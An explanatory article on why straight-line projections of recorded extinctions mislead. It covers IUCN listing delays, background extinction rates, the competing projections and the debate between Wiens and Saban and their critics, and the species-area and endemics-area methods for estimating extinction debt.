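# Non-linear change and thresholds in ecological collapse, and the limits of extrapolating extinction counts

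## Extinction counts, ecosystem collapse and the straight-line argument

Conservationists have recorded about a thousand extinctions since 1500. Some writers argue from that record that a mass extinction, usually defined as the loss of at least 75% of all species, must be many thousands of years away. They reason that a thousand extinctions in five centuries is two a year, while scientists know of more than two million species.

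Ecologists have reasons to doubt straight-line projections from extinction counts. Rates change, species can linger for decades after the damage that dooms them, and populations or whole ecosystems sometimes collapse suddenly. But some well-known methods have predicted far more extinctions than anyone has found, and sudden collapse is less common in experiments than its fame suggests. Weighing this evidence requires some care about what the count includes and which disaster people mean when they cite it.

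### How a species comes to be listed as extinct

The count comes from the Red List of Threatened Species of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), a union of governments and conservation organisations. Groups of specialists assess the species. For example, IUCN's *Rules of Procedure* make the charity BirdLife International responsible for birds.

The IUCN Red List places every species in one of nine categories. Not Evaluated covers species that nobody has assessed, and Data Deficient covers those that too little is known about. The other seven, in order of increasing risk, are Least Concern, Near Threatened, Vulnerable, Endangered, Critically Endangered, Extinct in the Wild and Extinct. "Threatened" means Vulnerable, Endangered or Critically Endangered. In *Has the Earth's sixth mass extinction already arrived?* (2011), Barnosky, Matzke and colleagues roughly estimated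 that a Vulnerable species has a more than 10% chance of dying out within a century, an Endangered one more than 20% within 20 years or five generations, and a Critically Endangered one more than 50% within ten years or three generations.

A species is Extinct in the Wild when it survives only in captivity or cultivation. Hunters had wiped out the wild herds of the Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, by the 1970s. Breeders returned descendants of captive animals to the desert, where more than 1,200 adults now live, according to Nitnaware (2026), in *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*. The species is now Near Threatened.

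Nitnaware (2026) reports in *44% of freshwater molluscs are threatened with extinction* that the Red List covers 180,090 species as of its 3 December 2026 update, and that 50,633 of them are threatened. Scientists have named roughly 2.2 million species, according to Zimmer's *Are We in the Midst of a Sixth Mass Extinction?*, so the list covers about 8% of named species, and many more have no name yet. Assessors have looked at nearly every known bird and mammal, but by 2020 they had looked at only about 1.5% of known invertebrates, the animals without backbones that make up most of the animal kingdom. Plants and fungi are less well covered than animals, and the better-covered groups tend to live on land, especially in forests, according to NECCA's *IUCN Red List*, a guide from Greece's environment agency.

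It is hard to say how much this matters. When Zimmer wrote, IUCN had recorded 63 insect extinctions among more than a million known species. Either insects are unusually resistant to extinction or few people were looking for losses. In 2015, the biologist Robert Cowie and his colleagues tried to get around this problem by asking mollusc specialists about 200 randomly chosen land snail species. The specialists judged that 10% were probably extinct. Extrapolating to all known species, Cowie's team estimated that 7.5 to 13% had been lost since 1500, or at least 150,000 species. IUCN had listed 882 extinct species in total by 2020.

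Random sampling is better than waiting for reports, but extrapolating from snails to all other species is a large step. In the December 2026 assessment, about 4% of freshwater molluscs were already extinct, compared with 0.4% of the other freshwater animals that IUCN has assessed. If land snails resemble freshwater molluscs, they are a poor proxy for beetles or fungi, and Cowie's total is probably too high. Even a tenth of that total would far exceed the official count.

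Extinction counts also lag because IUCN asks for exhaustive surveys before it accepts that a species has gone. The surveys must cover all the likely habitat, at the right seasons and times of day, over a period that suits the species' life cycle. The Northern Territory Government's *IUCN categories* quotes this wording for Extinct in the Wild. If the searches fall short, assessors leave the species in Critically Endangered and may add the tag "Possibly Extinct". They have reason to be cautious, because declaring a living species extinct may cut off the money that was protecting it. Conservationists call this mistake the Romeo error, after Romeo's belief that Juliet was dead when she was still alive.

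So species are listed as extinct late, often decades after they disappear. The slender-billed curlew, a wading bird that bred in Siberia and wintered around the Mediterranean, was last recorded in 1995. IUCN listed it as Extinct in October 2025, in an update that brought the total to 935 species, according to *IUCN Red List 2025* (2025). In July 2026 IUCN added 15 more animals, and *IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct* (Fräßdorf, 2026) reports when each was last recorded. One is a moth from the Azores known from a single specimen caught in 1903. Another is an Austrian spring snail last recorded in 1946. The little bettong, a small Australian marsupial, may have survived until about 1960, but zoologists described it as a species only in 2025, and it entered the list as extinct a year later.

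The same update also removed a Californian fly found alive in 2023 and a Balkan lake snail whose shells had reappeared, though nobody has yet confirmed a living one.

The year a species is declared extinct is therefore a poor guide to when it died out. IUCN declared 44 species extinct in 2025, according to Noticias Ambientales' *Last year 44 species were declared extinct*. Catherine Numa, who coordinates an IUCN species programme, says the number depends on which projects and studies are under way. Listings may jump because a team of museum taxonomists has finished a large revision, and may fall in a year when no team does.

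### The background extinction rate

The background extinction rate is the rate at which species die out outside mass extinctions. Palaeontologists estimate it from fossils, usually in extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). One species existing for one year makes one species-year, so 10,000 species over a century make a million. Zimmer writes that most estimates lie between 0.1 and 2 E/MSY depending on the group, which means at most two extinctions per century among 10,000 species.

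Mammals have the best data. Barnosky and colleagues counted 80 extinctions in 500 years among 5,570 species:

5,570 species × 500 years = 2.785 million species-years

80 extinctions ÷ 2.785 million species-years ≈ 29 E/MSY

The average background rate estimated from the fossil record was 1.8 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). At that rate, about five mammal species would have died out since 1500, so the recorded rate is about 16 times the background.

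Barnosky and colleagues themselves point out a problem with this comparison. Extinctions come in bursts, so a short window contains either a burst or nothing, and in windows of less than a thousand years the most common mammal rate is zero. A rate over 500 years therefore can't be compared directly with an average over a million years. To see whether the last five centuries could be an ordinary burst, they divided a million years into 2,000 windows of 500 years and calculated how many could have been as bad as the latest one without pushing the average above 1.8. At most 126 of them (6.3%) could have been, and only if no mammals went extinct in the rest. Recent centuries do look exceptional, but the 80 species lost are only 1.4% of mammals, and a high rate has to last a long time before it removes most of a group.

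### Four events that people run together

Of these events, only the extinction of a species raises the extinction count, and it may or may not disturb anything else.

An ecosystem collapse is the loss of an ecosystem's defining species, structure or functions, whether or not any species goes globally extinct. Northern California's forests of bull kelp, a giant seaweed, collapsed in this way. Starting in 2013, a disease killed most of the sea stars that eat sea urchins. A marine heatwave then stunted the kelp, and purple urchins multiplied and ate what was left. By 2016, more than 90% of the kelp canopy had disappeared along about 350 kilometres of coast. The abalone that fed on the kelp starved, and in 2018 the state closed the abalone fishery. Bull kelp still grows from California to Alaska, so the episode added nothing to the extinction count.

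Even when an ecosystem's collapse kills off a species, the extinction count can reflect little of the damage. Lake Pețea in Romania, fed by warm springs, dried up almost completely in 2014 because people had pumped out too much groundwater. Fräßdorf reports that a snail found nowhere else vanished from the wild with the lake, and that the last captive one died in 2016. Its extinction added one name to the Red List in 2026.

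A mass extinction is the loss of at least 75% of species in a geologically short time, typically under two million years. By that standard there have been five in about 540 million years. The most recent, 66 million years ago, killed off all dinosaurs except birds. The 75% threshold is a contested convention. In *Are We in a Sixth Mass Extinction?*, Bocchi, Bokulich and colleagues consider measuring extinctions by the number of species lost, the share of species lost, or either of these per unit of time. Each measure has problems. The number lost doesn't account for how many species existed, for instance, and the share lost per unit of time depends on three quantities that are hard to estimate from fossils. They conclude that, on one reasonable definition, the best evidence suggests no sixth mass extinction is under way, but they allow that other definitions could give a different answer.

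A catastrophe for people is different from both extinction and ecosystem collapse. People rely on other species for food, crop pollination, carbon storage and much else, and these benefits mostly depend on how many plants and animals there are and where they live. A bee species with two hundred survivors is not extinct, but it is too rare to be of use to an orchard. People can therefore be harmed well before a species goes extinct. Some losses may also do them no harm, as no human community seems to have suffered from the absence of the Azorean moth, whether or not it is extinct.

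### Five departures from a simple trend

Writers on collapse use "non-linear" loosely, for at least five things. They can occur together, but they have different consequences for a forecast.

- A curved trend is one in which the yearly change itself grows or shrinks smoothly. Savings at compound interest gain a little more each year, with no sudden jump.
- A delayed effect is one that appears long after its cause. Cut flowers look fresh in the vase for days, though their fate was settled when the stems were cut.
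- A threshold is a level of pressure, or of population size, beyond which the response becomes abruptly larger. A filling bath does nothing to the floor until the water reaches the rim; turn off the tap and the spilling stops.
- A tipping point is a threshold beyond which feedbacks keep the change going without further pressure. Lean back in a chair past the point of balance and it goes over by itself, faster the further it tilts.
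- Hysteresis is the need to reduce pressure well below the level that caused a collapse before the system recovers. Press a light switch slowly and the lamp comes on at one position of the lever, but it goes off only once the lever has moved back well past that position.

"Pressure" here means any outside force on an ecosystem, such as habitat loss, harvesting, warming or pollution. A forecaster with enough data can fit a curved trend and extend it, but data from the safe side of a threshold may contain no hint of where the threshold lies. A manager who eases the pressure just after a threshold can expect the ecosystem to improve, but the same action may achieve nothing past a tipping point.

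### The straight-line argument

Linear extrapolation assumes the same number of losses in every future year. Some writers on internet forums have turned it into a case against worrying about biodiversity loss, and the case, with its hidden steps written out, goes like this:

1. Recorded extinctions show the present rate of extinction.
2. That rate will continue.
3. Harm to people stays small until most species are gone.
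4. So catastrophe is thousands of years away.

The last line is a conclusion drawn from the other three. The first two can only give a date for a mass extinction. Concluding that it would be a catastrophe for people also requires the claim about harm, which usually goes unstated. Someone could therefore accept the count and the projection and still reject the conclusion.

Each step can produce an estimate that is too low or too high. Recorded extinctions probably understate the present rate, because many invertebrates have not been examined and species are listed as extinct only after a long delay. But a run of new listings can also look like a surge when most of the species died out generations ago, and estimates scaled up from a vulnerable group such as snails may be too high.

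Whether the trend will continue is just as uncertain. Pressures may intensify or ease, and researchers disagree about whether extinctions have already slowed. Some declines have reversed. Nitnaware reports that the sei whale has gone from around 15,000 adults in the mid-1970s to around 45,000 since whaling stopped across most of its range. A pessimist who counts all 50,633 threatened species as lost is also making an assumption. Barnosky and colleagues ran such a scenario for mammals, but they called it a worst case and said they did not regard those species as inevitably doomed.

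The loss of kelp forests harmed people on a small scale without any global extinction. It is much less clear whether such collapses could add up to a catastrophe. People can sometimes replace what they lose with hatcheries, managed hives or different crops, and where they can, even heavy species losses might do less harm than ecologists fear. A flaw in the straight-line argument removes one reason to think that catastrophe is thousands of years away, but it doesn't establish an earlier date.

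## Projecting an extinction count forward

The straight-line argument uses the recorded rate of two extinctions a year. At that rate, 75% of the 2.2 million named species would take 825,000 years to disappear. For 75% of the roughly 180,000 species that IUCN has assessed, the same thousand extinctions give a figure of about 67,500 years. Both figures depend on the yearly number staying constant.

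### Four projections from one starting rate

To show how much that assumption matters, the projections below start from the same present rate and differ only in what happens next. They assume that 0.02% of species die out this year. That is about 440 of the named species, far more than the official two, but close to what Cowie's estimate from land snails implies, since 0.02% a year for 500 years comes to 10%. In the formulas, r is the starting rate (0.0002), t is the number of years, and L is the share of today's species lost after t years.

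- If the same number of species die out every year (linear extrapolation), L = rt. Losses reach 75% when t = 0.75/r = 3,750 years.
- If the same fraction of the surviving species die out every year, L = 1 − e^(−rt). Losses reach 75% when t = ln 4/r, or about 6,930 years. It takes longer because 0.02% of a shrinking total is a shrinking number.
- If yearly losses grow by g = 2% a year, L = (r/g)(e^(gt) − 1). Losses reach 75% when t = ln(1 + 0.75g/r)/g = ln 76/0.02, or about 217 years.
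- If yearly losses fall by d = 1% a year, L = (r/d)(1 − e^(−dt)). However long one waits, L never exceeds r/d, which is 2%, so losses never get to 75%.

| Yearly losses | Lost after 50 years | Lost after 200 years | Years to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3,750 |
| Same fraction of survivors | 1.0% | 3.9% | 6,930 |
| Growing 2% a year | 1.7% | 54% | 217 |
| Falling 1% a year | 0.8% | 1.7% | Never |

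After 50 years the four totals are still within one percentage point of each other. By then yearly losses would have nearly tripled in the growing case and dropped by about 40% in the falling one. These changes would be easy to see in a complete record but might not be in a patchy one. In the growing case, half of all losses in the 217-year projection come in its last 34 years.

That projection is no more realistic than the others. In its final year, 1.5% of today's species would go extinct, 76 times the starting rate. It is hard to think of a pressure that would grow so steadily for two centuries.

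### A projection of 2,604 to 34,808 years

A 2026 preprint, *We might not notice a 'mass' extinction*, applies this kind of arithmetic to published estimates of the present rate. It calculates that 75% of species would be gone in 2,604 years at a loss of 0.053% a year, or in 34,808 years at 0.004% a year.

Those times are consistent with losing a constant fraction of the remaining species each year. The formula ln 4/r gives about 2,616 years for the faster rate and 34,657 for the slower, both within half a percent of the published figures, and rounding in the quoted rates could explain the difference. Losing a constant number of species each year would instead give about 1,415 to 18,750 years. The thirteenfold spread in the answers comes entirely from the thirteenfold spread in estimates of today's rate, and does not account for the possibility that the rate will change. If losses grew by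 2% a year, the same two starting rates would give about 169 and 296 years. The disputed starting rate would then matter much less than whether the growth continued.

The range is compatible with a mass extinction, even though it may sound reassuring. According to the preprint, the Permian-Triassic extinction, the worst in the fossil record, lasted 12,000 to 108,000 years. The usual definition of a mass extinction allows up to two million years.

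The study was mainly about whether anyone could confirm a mass extinction while it was happening. A species has to be described before anyone can list it as extinct, so the answer depends on how many species exist and how fast taxonomists name them. The researchers tried totals from under 1.8 million to 163.2 million animal species, and assumed that taxonomists name about 13,110 new animals a year, rising by about 77 each year. With the highest species total and the highest extinction rate, some 86,500 animal species would vanish in the first year, more than six times as many as taxonomists would describe. Across all the combinations tried, the risk of failing to recognise a mass extinction was 49%. That percentage depends on which combinations the researchers included, so it is a poor guide to the actual odds.

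### Rates over centuries and over millions of years

Extinction rates measured over short windows are hard to compare with rates measured over long ones, a problem that already complicated the mammal figures. One mammal extinction in a single year is a rate of 180 E/MSY, but the same extinction averaged over 500 years is a rate of 0.36. The highest mammal rates that Barnosky and colleagues found in the last thousand years range from about 24 E/MSY, measured over the whole millennium, to 693, measured over one year.

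Averaging over a long period can also hide a mass extinction. An estimated 76% of species died out at the end of the Cretaceous, 66 million years ago, and Barnosky and colleagues put the duration at anywhere from less than a year to 2.5 million years. The loss works out to 0.3 E/MSY, an ordinary background rate, if it took 2.5 million years, but 760,000 E/MSY if it took one year. Hatfield, Allen and colleagues explain in *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?* that most fossil data blur short pulses of extinction into the quiet periods around them, because the best reliable resolution is often hundreds of thousands of years.

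The claim that species are dying out faster now than in past mass extinctions may be true but uninformative, because it depends on how long those extinctions took. Barnosky and colleagues found that birds, mammals and amphibians have disappeared faster over the last 500 years than species did in any of the five mass extinctions, if those took hundreds of thousands of years or more. If each had taken only 500 years, all five would have been faster than today's losses.

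Some researchers prefer to compare the total share of species lost. On that measure, Hatfield and colleagues conclude that the present episode is still far smaller than the end-Cretaceous extinction but has probably surpassed most other extinction events of the last 66 million years. They count human-caused losses from about 130,000 years ago, so they include mammoths and other large animals that a count starting in 1500 omits. *Forty years later*, a 2023 review of the five mass extinctions, describes current losses as perhaps the second fastest in half a billion years but very small in total so far.

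### Starting from threatened species

Barnosky and colleagues also made projections, and some of theirs came out in centuries because they started from species at risk. They supposed that every threatened species would die out within 100 years and that losses would then continue at the same pace. They repeated the calculation for Critically Endangered species alone, and again with the deaths spread over 500 years. The results, in years until 75% of each group is gone, were:

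| Species assumed to die out | Amphibians | Mammals | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All threatened, within 100 years | 242 | 334 | 537 |
| Critically Endangered only, within 100 years | 890 | 1,519 | 2,265 |
| All threatened, within 500 years | 1,209 | 1,672 | 2,683 |
| Critically Endangered only, within 500 years | 4,452 | 7,593 | 11,326 |

These projections are also linear, but they assume a higher rate of loss. Reaching 75% in 334 years means losing about 22% of today's mammal species each century. At the average pace of the 80 mammal extinctions recorded since 1500, it would take about 26,000 years. The faster projection assumes that every mammal species now listed as threatened dies out within the first 100 years. For that rate to continue, a similar number of species that assessors currently consider safer would have to decline and die out in each following century.

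Ceballos, Ehrlich and Raven (2020), in *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation*, counted 515 species of land vertebrates with fewer than 1,000 individuals left and supposed that all of them would be extinct by 2050. Together with the 543 vertebrate species lost since 1900, that would make 1,058 extinctions in 150 years, 117 times the roughly nine expected at the background rate. Most of the acceleration in this scenario is assumed. Recorded losses average four or five species a year, whereas the scenario has 17 a year until 2050. Even if all 515 died out, the total would be 3.6% of the roughly 29,400 species in the study.

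The three authors regard acceleration as certain because the human population and its consumption are still growing. That is a reasonable argument about causes, but it doesn't show whether extinctions have been speeding up.

### The record since about 1900

Kristen Saban and John Wiens, who worked together at the University of Arizona, studied when, where and why 912 plant and animal species went extinct over the last 500 years. They found that extinctions peaked about a century ago and have since declined among plants, land vertebrates and arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and crustaceans (Stolte, 2025, *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*).

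In a passage that the blog Climate Science (2026) reprints, Saban and Wiens report a statistically significant decline in extinction rates only for arthropods and plants, each based on 12 data points. Rates also trend downward for all species together, and for birds, mammals and land vertebrates separately, but chance could explain these trends. Their data show no sign of acceleration, but a general decline is less certain than the headline suggests.

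Wiens and Saban had earlier done a similar study of genera, the groups one level above species. Ceballos and Ehrlich had reported in 2023 that land vertebrates were losing genera at a rapidly accelerating pace. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025) covered all plants and animals and found 102 extinct genera since 1500, or 0.45% of genera with at least one species on the Red List. Birds accounted for 37 and mammals for 21. About three quarters of the lost genera had lived only on islands, and at least 79 of the 102 had contained a single species.

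Wiens and Saban give two reasons for their disagreement with Ceballos and Ehrlich, who had plotted the cumulative number of lost genera, which can never go down, and had looked only at whole centuries. Counted by century, losses in Wiens and Saban's own data also rise from the 1500s to the 1900s. Counted by decade, losses were highest in the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s, then fell significantly up to the 2010s. The 37 other genera that IUCN lists as possibly extinct fit this decline less well, because their worst decade was the 1960s. Including them doesn't move the overall peak, but it makes losses fairly high in some decades between the 1960s and the 2000s.

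### The case against extrapolating, and the replies

Stolte reports that Saban and Wiens object to any projection from recent extinctions because it assumes past losses are a fair sample of future ones. They found that a group's past losses only weakly predict how threatened it is now. Mongabay, an environmental news site, adds that nearly two thirds of the 912 species lived only on islands, where rats, goats, pigs and other introduced species caused most of the losses. On the continents, three quarters of the losses were in rivers and lakes. Most threatened species today live on the mainland and are threatened mainly by habitat destruction. Extinctions caused by habitat loss have risen over time, while those caused by invasive species and overharvesting have fallen.

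An extinction total that combines a shrinking cause with a growing one can mislead in either direction. If nine tenths of the starting rate of 0.02% a year came from an old cause that faded by 1% a year, and one tenth came from a new cause that grew by 2% a year, yearly losses would fall for the first 50 years. Extending that trend would suggest very few extinctions, but total losses would reach 75% after about 330 years. These numbers are invented, and a real cause might stop growing long before then, but they show why past slowing is weak evidence about future losses if the causes are changing.

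Wiens told Science News in *A sixth mass extinction?* that climate change could remove 30 or 40% of species in the next 100 years. If that pace continued, losses would pass 75% in roughly 190 to 250 years, about as soon as in Barnosky's steepest scenario. Wiens does not extrapolate that far, and he stresses that 40% is only about half of what a mass extinction requires. In 2016 he thought a mass extinction was likely within 50 to 100 years if people did nothing, according to The Spectator Australia's *Is the 'sixth mass extinction' a myth?* (2025).

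Cowie, Philippe Bouchet and Benoît Fontaine objected that Wiens and Saban had divided known extinctions by all named species, including the great majority that nobody has assessed. They also complained that playing down a sixth mass extinction would support "those who would happily allow it to happen", a phrase quoted in The Spectator Australia. Only the first objection bears on whether Wiens and Saban's finding is right, and it deserves an answer based on evidence.

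Wiens and Saban (2025) kept to their view in *Proponents of the Sixth Mass Extinction admit it is unsupported*. Cowie et al. (2022) had written that a mass extinction, in the sense of losing 75% of species, has not yet occurred. But they also thought one had probably started, so they did not admit that the idea is unsupported. The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest, and much of their dispute is over whether "mass extinction" can describe the early part of a process that people might still stop.

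Ceballos and Ehrlich responded to the study of genera by telling Science News that falling populations matter more than whether the last individual of a species is alive. Ehrlich added that counts of extinct species mean nothing if insects survive only in small remnants. They may well be right about what matters to people, but this shifts the argument from extinctions to abundance and does little to defend their earlier claim that losses of genera were accelerating. Wiens and Saban note that the 2023 study offered no evidence linking lost genera to the collapse of civilisation, and they doubt that losing a genus from one island has much effect on ecosystems worldwide.

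### Why recorded losses slowed

Wiens and Saban suggest that conservation explains part of the slowdown, and there is good evidence for this. Penny Langhammer and her colleagues reviewed 665 conservation trials in 2024 and, as Mongabay reports, found that about two thirds of the interventions had improved biodiversity or slowed its decline. The largest measurable gains came from removing invasive species on islands. However, there was little organised conservation in the decades just after 1900, so it probably explains the later part of the slowdown better than the beginning.

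The most vulnerable species may also have died out early. A flightless bird that evolved without predators can disappear within decades of the first rats arriving, and once such species are gone, rats have fewer easy victims. This would explain why extinctions began to fall before there was much conservation work. It offers little reassurance about mainland species, because those that survived rats and hunters may still not survive the loss of their forest.

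Delays in listing extinctions must also explain some of the decline. Wiens and Saban dated each extinction by the last record of the genus, and IUCN may take decades to accept a loss, as it did with the slender-billed curlew. More losses from the 1990s and later will be listed after similar delays. But Wiens and Saban point out that the decline spans more than a century, and that dropping the 2010s from the analysis made little difference.

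Dating extinctions by a species' last record could also inflate the old peak. The Azorean moth, for example, counts as a loss from the 1900s, though it may have survived unseen for decades after its only capture. Collectors of that period gathered many species that nobody has looked for since. This matters less for birds and mammals, which people have watched more closely, and their record probably reflects a real slowdown with several causes. The shape of the curve is much more doubtful for insects and snails.

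### Extinctions that nobody recorded

The gap between recorded and actual losses is large, but its estimated size depends heavily on the denominator. Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine (2022) report in *The Sixth Mass Extinction* that the 299 mollusc species IUCN listed as extinct in 2020 were about 0.4% of all known mollusc species, but 4.6% of those IUCN had assessed with enough data to judge.

The smaller percentage counts every unexamined species as alive. The larger one is valid only if the assessed species are a fair sample, and they are not, because assessors often pick species that already seem to be in trouble. Cowie and colleagues give the example of diving beetles. IUCN had assessed 24 of the 4,000 species and listed six as extinct, but this does not show that a quarter of all diving beetles are gone, and one of the six has since been found alive. Wiens and Saban found the same bias in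 insects. In 32 genera, every species that IUCN had assessed was extinct, although other species in the same genus were still living.

The random survey of 200 land snail species avoids the problem. After re-assessing it, Cowie and colleagues estimated that 10 to 17% of land snail species have been lost. Including marine molluscs, which have lost few species, lowers the figure to 4 to 7% of all molluscs, so here the larger percentage was nearer the truth. Extending the estimate to all life requires assuming that other invertebrates outside the sea have fared like land snails, that three quarters of species live outside the sea, and that marine losses are close to zero. Three quarters of 10 to 17% gives their estimate of 7.5 to 13% of all species.

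Cowie and colleagues call the assumption about other invertebrates bold. Land snails often live in very small areas, especially on islands. On Rurutu, in French Polynesia, one snail family had 19 species that lived nowhere else, and surveyors found only their empty shells. Many flying insects have wider ranges, and Cowie and colleagues think butterflies and dragonflies have probably lost a smaller share of their species than other insects. But snails leave shells, so an extinct snail species can still be counted, while most insects leave nothing that anyone can identify.

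Extinction counts miss some known species because IUCN hesitates to declare them extinct. In 2020 it listed 986 species as possibly extinct, either everywhere or in the wild, more than its whole list of extinct species. The counts also miss species that died out before anyone described them. Essl and co-authors call all such gaps "dark extinctions". The University of Vienna's *Shining a Light on "Dark Extinctions"* (2026) reports their proposal that the Red List explicitly recognise these extinctions and use evidence from bones and shells to include earlier losses caused by humans.

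Counting undocumented extinctions raises the estimated rate but doesn't show whether that rate is rising or falling. Cowie and colleagues' total of 150,000 to 260,000 species averages 300 to 520 a year since 1500, but a single survey cannot show how many of those species died out in the 1890s and how many in the 1990s. People settling the Pacific islands may have wiped out as many as 2,000 bird species before 1500, though that may be an overestimate. Wiens and Saban argue that including such early waves of extinction would strengthen the case for a recent slowdown.

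### The forecasts of 1979 to 1981

Projections far steeper than a straight line have a poor record. In *The Sinking Ark* (1979), the conservationist Norman Myers supposed that a million species might disappear in the last quarter of the twentieth century, an average of 40,000 a year. The biologist Thomas Lovejoy estimated for the US government's *Global 2000* report (1980) that 15 to 20% of all species could be gone by 2000. He based this on expected forest loss and the species-area relationship, the rule that larger areas hold more species. In *Extinction* (1981), Paul and Anne Ehrlich suggested that half of all species could be gone by about 2000 and nearly all by 2025.

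Birds and mammals, the animals people watch most closely, have not died out at anything like this rate. Cowie and colleagues count 249 species of them lost since 1500, about 1.5% of those with enough data to judge. Lovejoy's percentages would have meant about 2,600 to 3,500 bird and mammal extinctions in 20 years. The comparison is a little unfair, since the forecasters were thinking mainly of tropical insects with small ranges, most of them unnamed. But even for all known species, and including unrecorded losses, Cowie and colleagues estimate that 7.5 to 13% died out over five centuries, less than Lovejoy expected in two decades.

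These forecasts were therefore probably too high, even allowing for unrecorded extinctions. Myers assumed a total number of future extinctions and divided it by 25 years, without basing it on an observed trend. Lovejoy had a method, and its defenders can argue that many of the species it predicted would be lost were still alive in 2000, but in patches of forest too small to sustain them.

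## Why extinctions lag behind habitat loss and population decline

Thomas Lovejoy's extinction forecast for the year 2000 failed, but ecologists still use the formula behind it. The formula estimates how many species will go extinct because of a given loss of habitat, but not when. Critics say it overestimates the number, however long the extinctions take.

### From lost habitat to lost species

Ecologists usually write the species-area relationship as S = cA^z, where S is the number of species, A is the area, and c and z are constants fitted to survey data. They often call z the slope because a graph of log S against log A is a straight line with slope z. The common value of 0.25 comes from theoretical work in the 1970s on how abundance varies among species, according to Solymos (2012), but slopes in real surveys vary greatly with the size of the area.

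Suppose farmers clear an area a from a forest of area A. If the remaining forest keeps as many species as the formula gives for its size, then:

share of species left = c(A − a)^z ÷ cA^z = (1 − a/A)^z

share of species lost = 1 − (1 − a/A)^z

With a species–area exponent (z) of 0.25, clearing half the forest eliminates 1 − 0.5^0.25, or about 16%, of its species. Clearing nine tenths eliminates about 44%, and clearing the last tenth eliminates the remaining 56%. Someone who extrapolated in a straight line from the first half would expect clearing the whole forest to eliminate 32% of its species instead of all of them.

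### The first individual and the last

The species-area formula usually predicts far more extinctions than anyone observes. Ecologists had explained the gap as extinction debt, meaning species that are still alive but expected to die out because of damage already done. *Species-area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* (He and Hubbell, 2011) argued that the gap was largely a sampling error.

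A surveyor counts a species after finding one individual, but clearing land wipes out a species only when it destroys the last one. Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell showed mathematically that the area needed to reach the last individual is larger, and almost always much larger, than the area needed to find the first. They therefore preferred the endemics-area relationship, which gives the number of species found only inside an area of a given size. These species disappear at once if people destroy that area.

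In an invented example, a valley has four equal sections in a row and five species. One species lives only in the first section and one only in the last. Each of the other three lives in two neighbouring sections: the first and second, the second and third, or the third and fourth. Clearing the two middle sections would eliminate only the species that lives nowhere else, because the other four would survive at the ends. But a surveyor who searched only the middle sections would find three species, and might infer that half the valley supports three species and that clearing half would eliminate two.

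He and Hubbell illustrated the idea with a worldwide network of large forest plots, where researchers had mapped the trees, and with the ranges of passerines (perching birds) in the continental United States. They found that the usual method can overestimate extinctions by more than 160%.

These plots were never cleared, so the test compared two calculations from maps without checking either against real extinctions. It also covered only immediate extinctions. He and Hubbell warned that their result was no reason for complacency, because habitat loss remains a real and growing threat.

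### Which land people clear

Henrique Pereira and two colleagues objected that the usual method does not always overestimate extinctions, because the result depends on which land people destroy. In the valley, clearing the two end sections kills two species, as the surveyor's calculation predicted. *He and Hubbell reply* (2012) answered that Pereira's arguments were not substantiated.

Thomas and Williamson (2012) raised different objections in *Extinction and climate change*. They thought He and Hubbell's estimates were biased and that data of this kind were unsuitable for calculating extinction risks. They added that He and Hubbell's remarks on climate change ignored recent observations and estimates from other methods. He and Hubbell agreed that species die out for many reasons besides habitat loss.

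Jacob Bock Axelsen and three colleagues made the next challenge, arguing that the usual method was correct. He and Hubbell (2013) replied in *Estimating extinction from species-area relationships*, explaining when it works. Subtracting the species in the remaining land from the original total gives the exact number lost. But forecasters rarely know how many species the remaining land holds, so they estimate it from a curve fitted to other pieces of land. In the valley, this is like using a survey of the two middle sections to guess what lives in the two end ones. This works only if species are scattered at random, and real species tend to cluster. He and Hubbell concluded that nobody should use the method in practice until the theory improves.

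Keil, Storch and Jetz (2015), in *On the decline of biodiversity due to area loss*, showed that the endemics-area method fits habitat loss that starts inside a region and spreads outward, while the species-area method fits loss that starts at the edges and moves inward. They simulated both patterns, and a third with random clearing, using the ranges of amphibians, birds and mammals in nine regions on four continents. Inward loss removed the most species and random loss the fewest. The pattern of destruction had a larger effect than the average size of the species' ranges.

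Habitat loss that spread inward removed amphibian species, many of which have small ranges, almost in proportion to the area lost. Clearing half a region this way would remove far more than the 16% of species calculated from the textbook slope. Keil and colleagues also showed that the endemics-area method could in theory give a higher figure than the usual method if every range lies wholly inside the region. He and Hubbell's claim that the usual method always overestimates losses was therefore too strong, although they were right about clearing that spreads outward.

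### Losses that come later

The endemics-area and species-area relationships can both predict extinctions correctly, but for different times after habitat loss. Rybicki and Hanski (2013), in *Species-area relationships and extinctions caused by habitat loss and fragmentation*, simulated many species in varied landscapes and followed them after habitat loss. The endemics-area relationship predicted the immediate extinctions. Many other species survived at first in populations too small to last, and died out soon afterwards. A species-area slope of about 0.1 or slightly less, typical of continuous land, predicted short-term losses well, while a slope of about 0.25, typical of islands and separate fragments, predicted long-term losses.

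| Habitat destroyed | Species lost in the short term (z = 0.1) | Species lost in the long term (z = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.8% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| 80% | 14.9% | 33.1% |

In each row, the difference between the two columns is the extinction debt. Rybicki and Hanski accept that the endemics-area relationship gives the immediate losses, so they disagree with He and Hubbell mainly about what happens to the species that survive at first. The simulations cannot settle this disagreement, because the delayed extinctions follow from assumptions about how small populations fare.

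Rybicki and Hanski found that even the steeper slope underestimates extinctions when less than about a fifth of a landscape remains and it is badly broken up. Clustering the surviving fragments reduced this extra loss. Fattorini, Ulrich and Matthews conclude in *Using the species–area relationship to predict extinctions* that no method relying on area alone is likely to predict extinctions perfectly.

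### Scattered clearing

People rarely clear land outward from a single point. Takashina and Kusumoto (2026), in *Species Extinction Curves Under Emergent Spatiotemporal Land‐Use Processes*, modeled land conversion as new patches that keep appearing, spread and merge. They placed hundreds of species with circular ranges in a square region and counted a species as extinct once conversion covered its whole range. They compared clearing from a single starting point with clearing from many, averaging 100 runs of each scenario.

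Scattered clearing at first caused fewer extinctions than clearing the same area outward from one point. Small clearings rarely cover a species' whole range, so most species kept some habitat. As the clearings merged and closed in on the remaining habitat, extinctions rose more sharply than they did with outward clearing. An early extinction count would therefore give little sign of the later losses.

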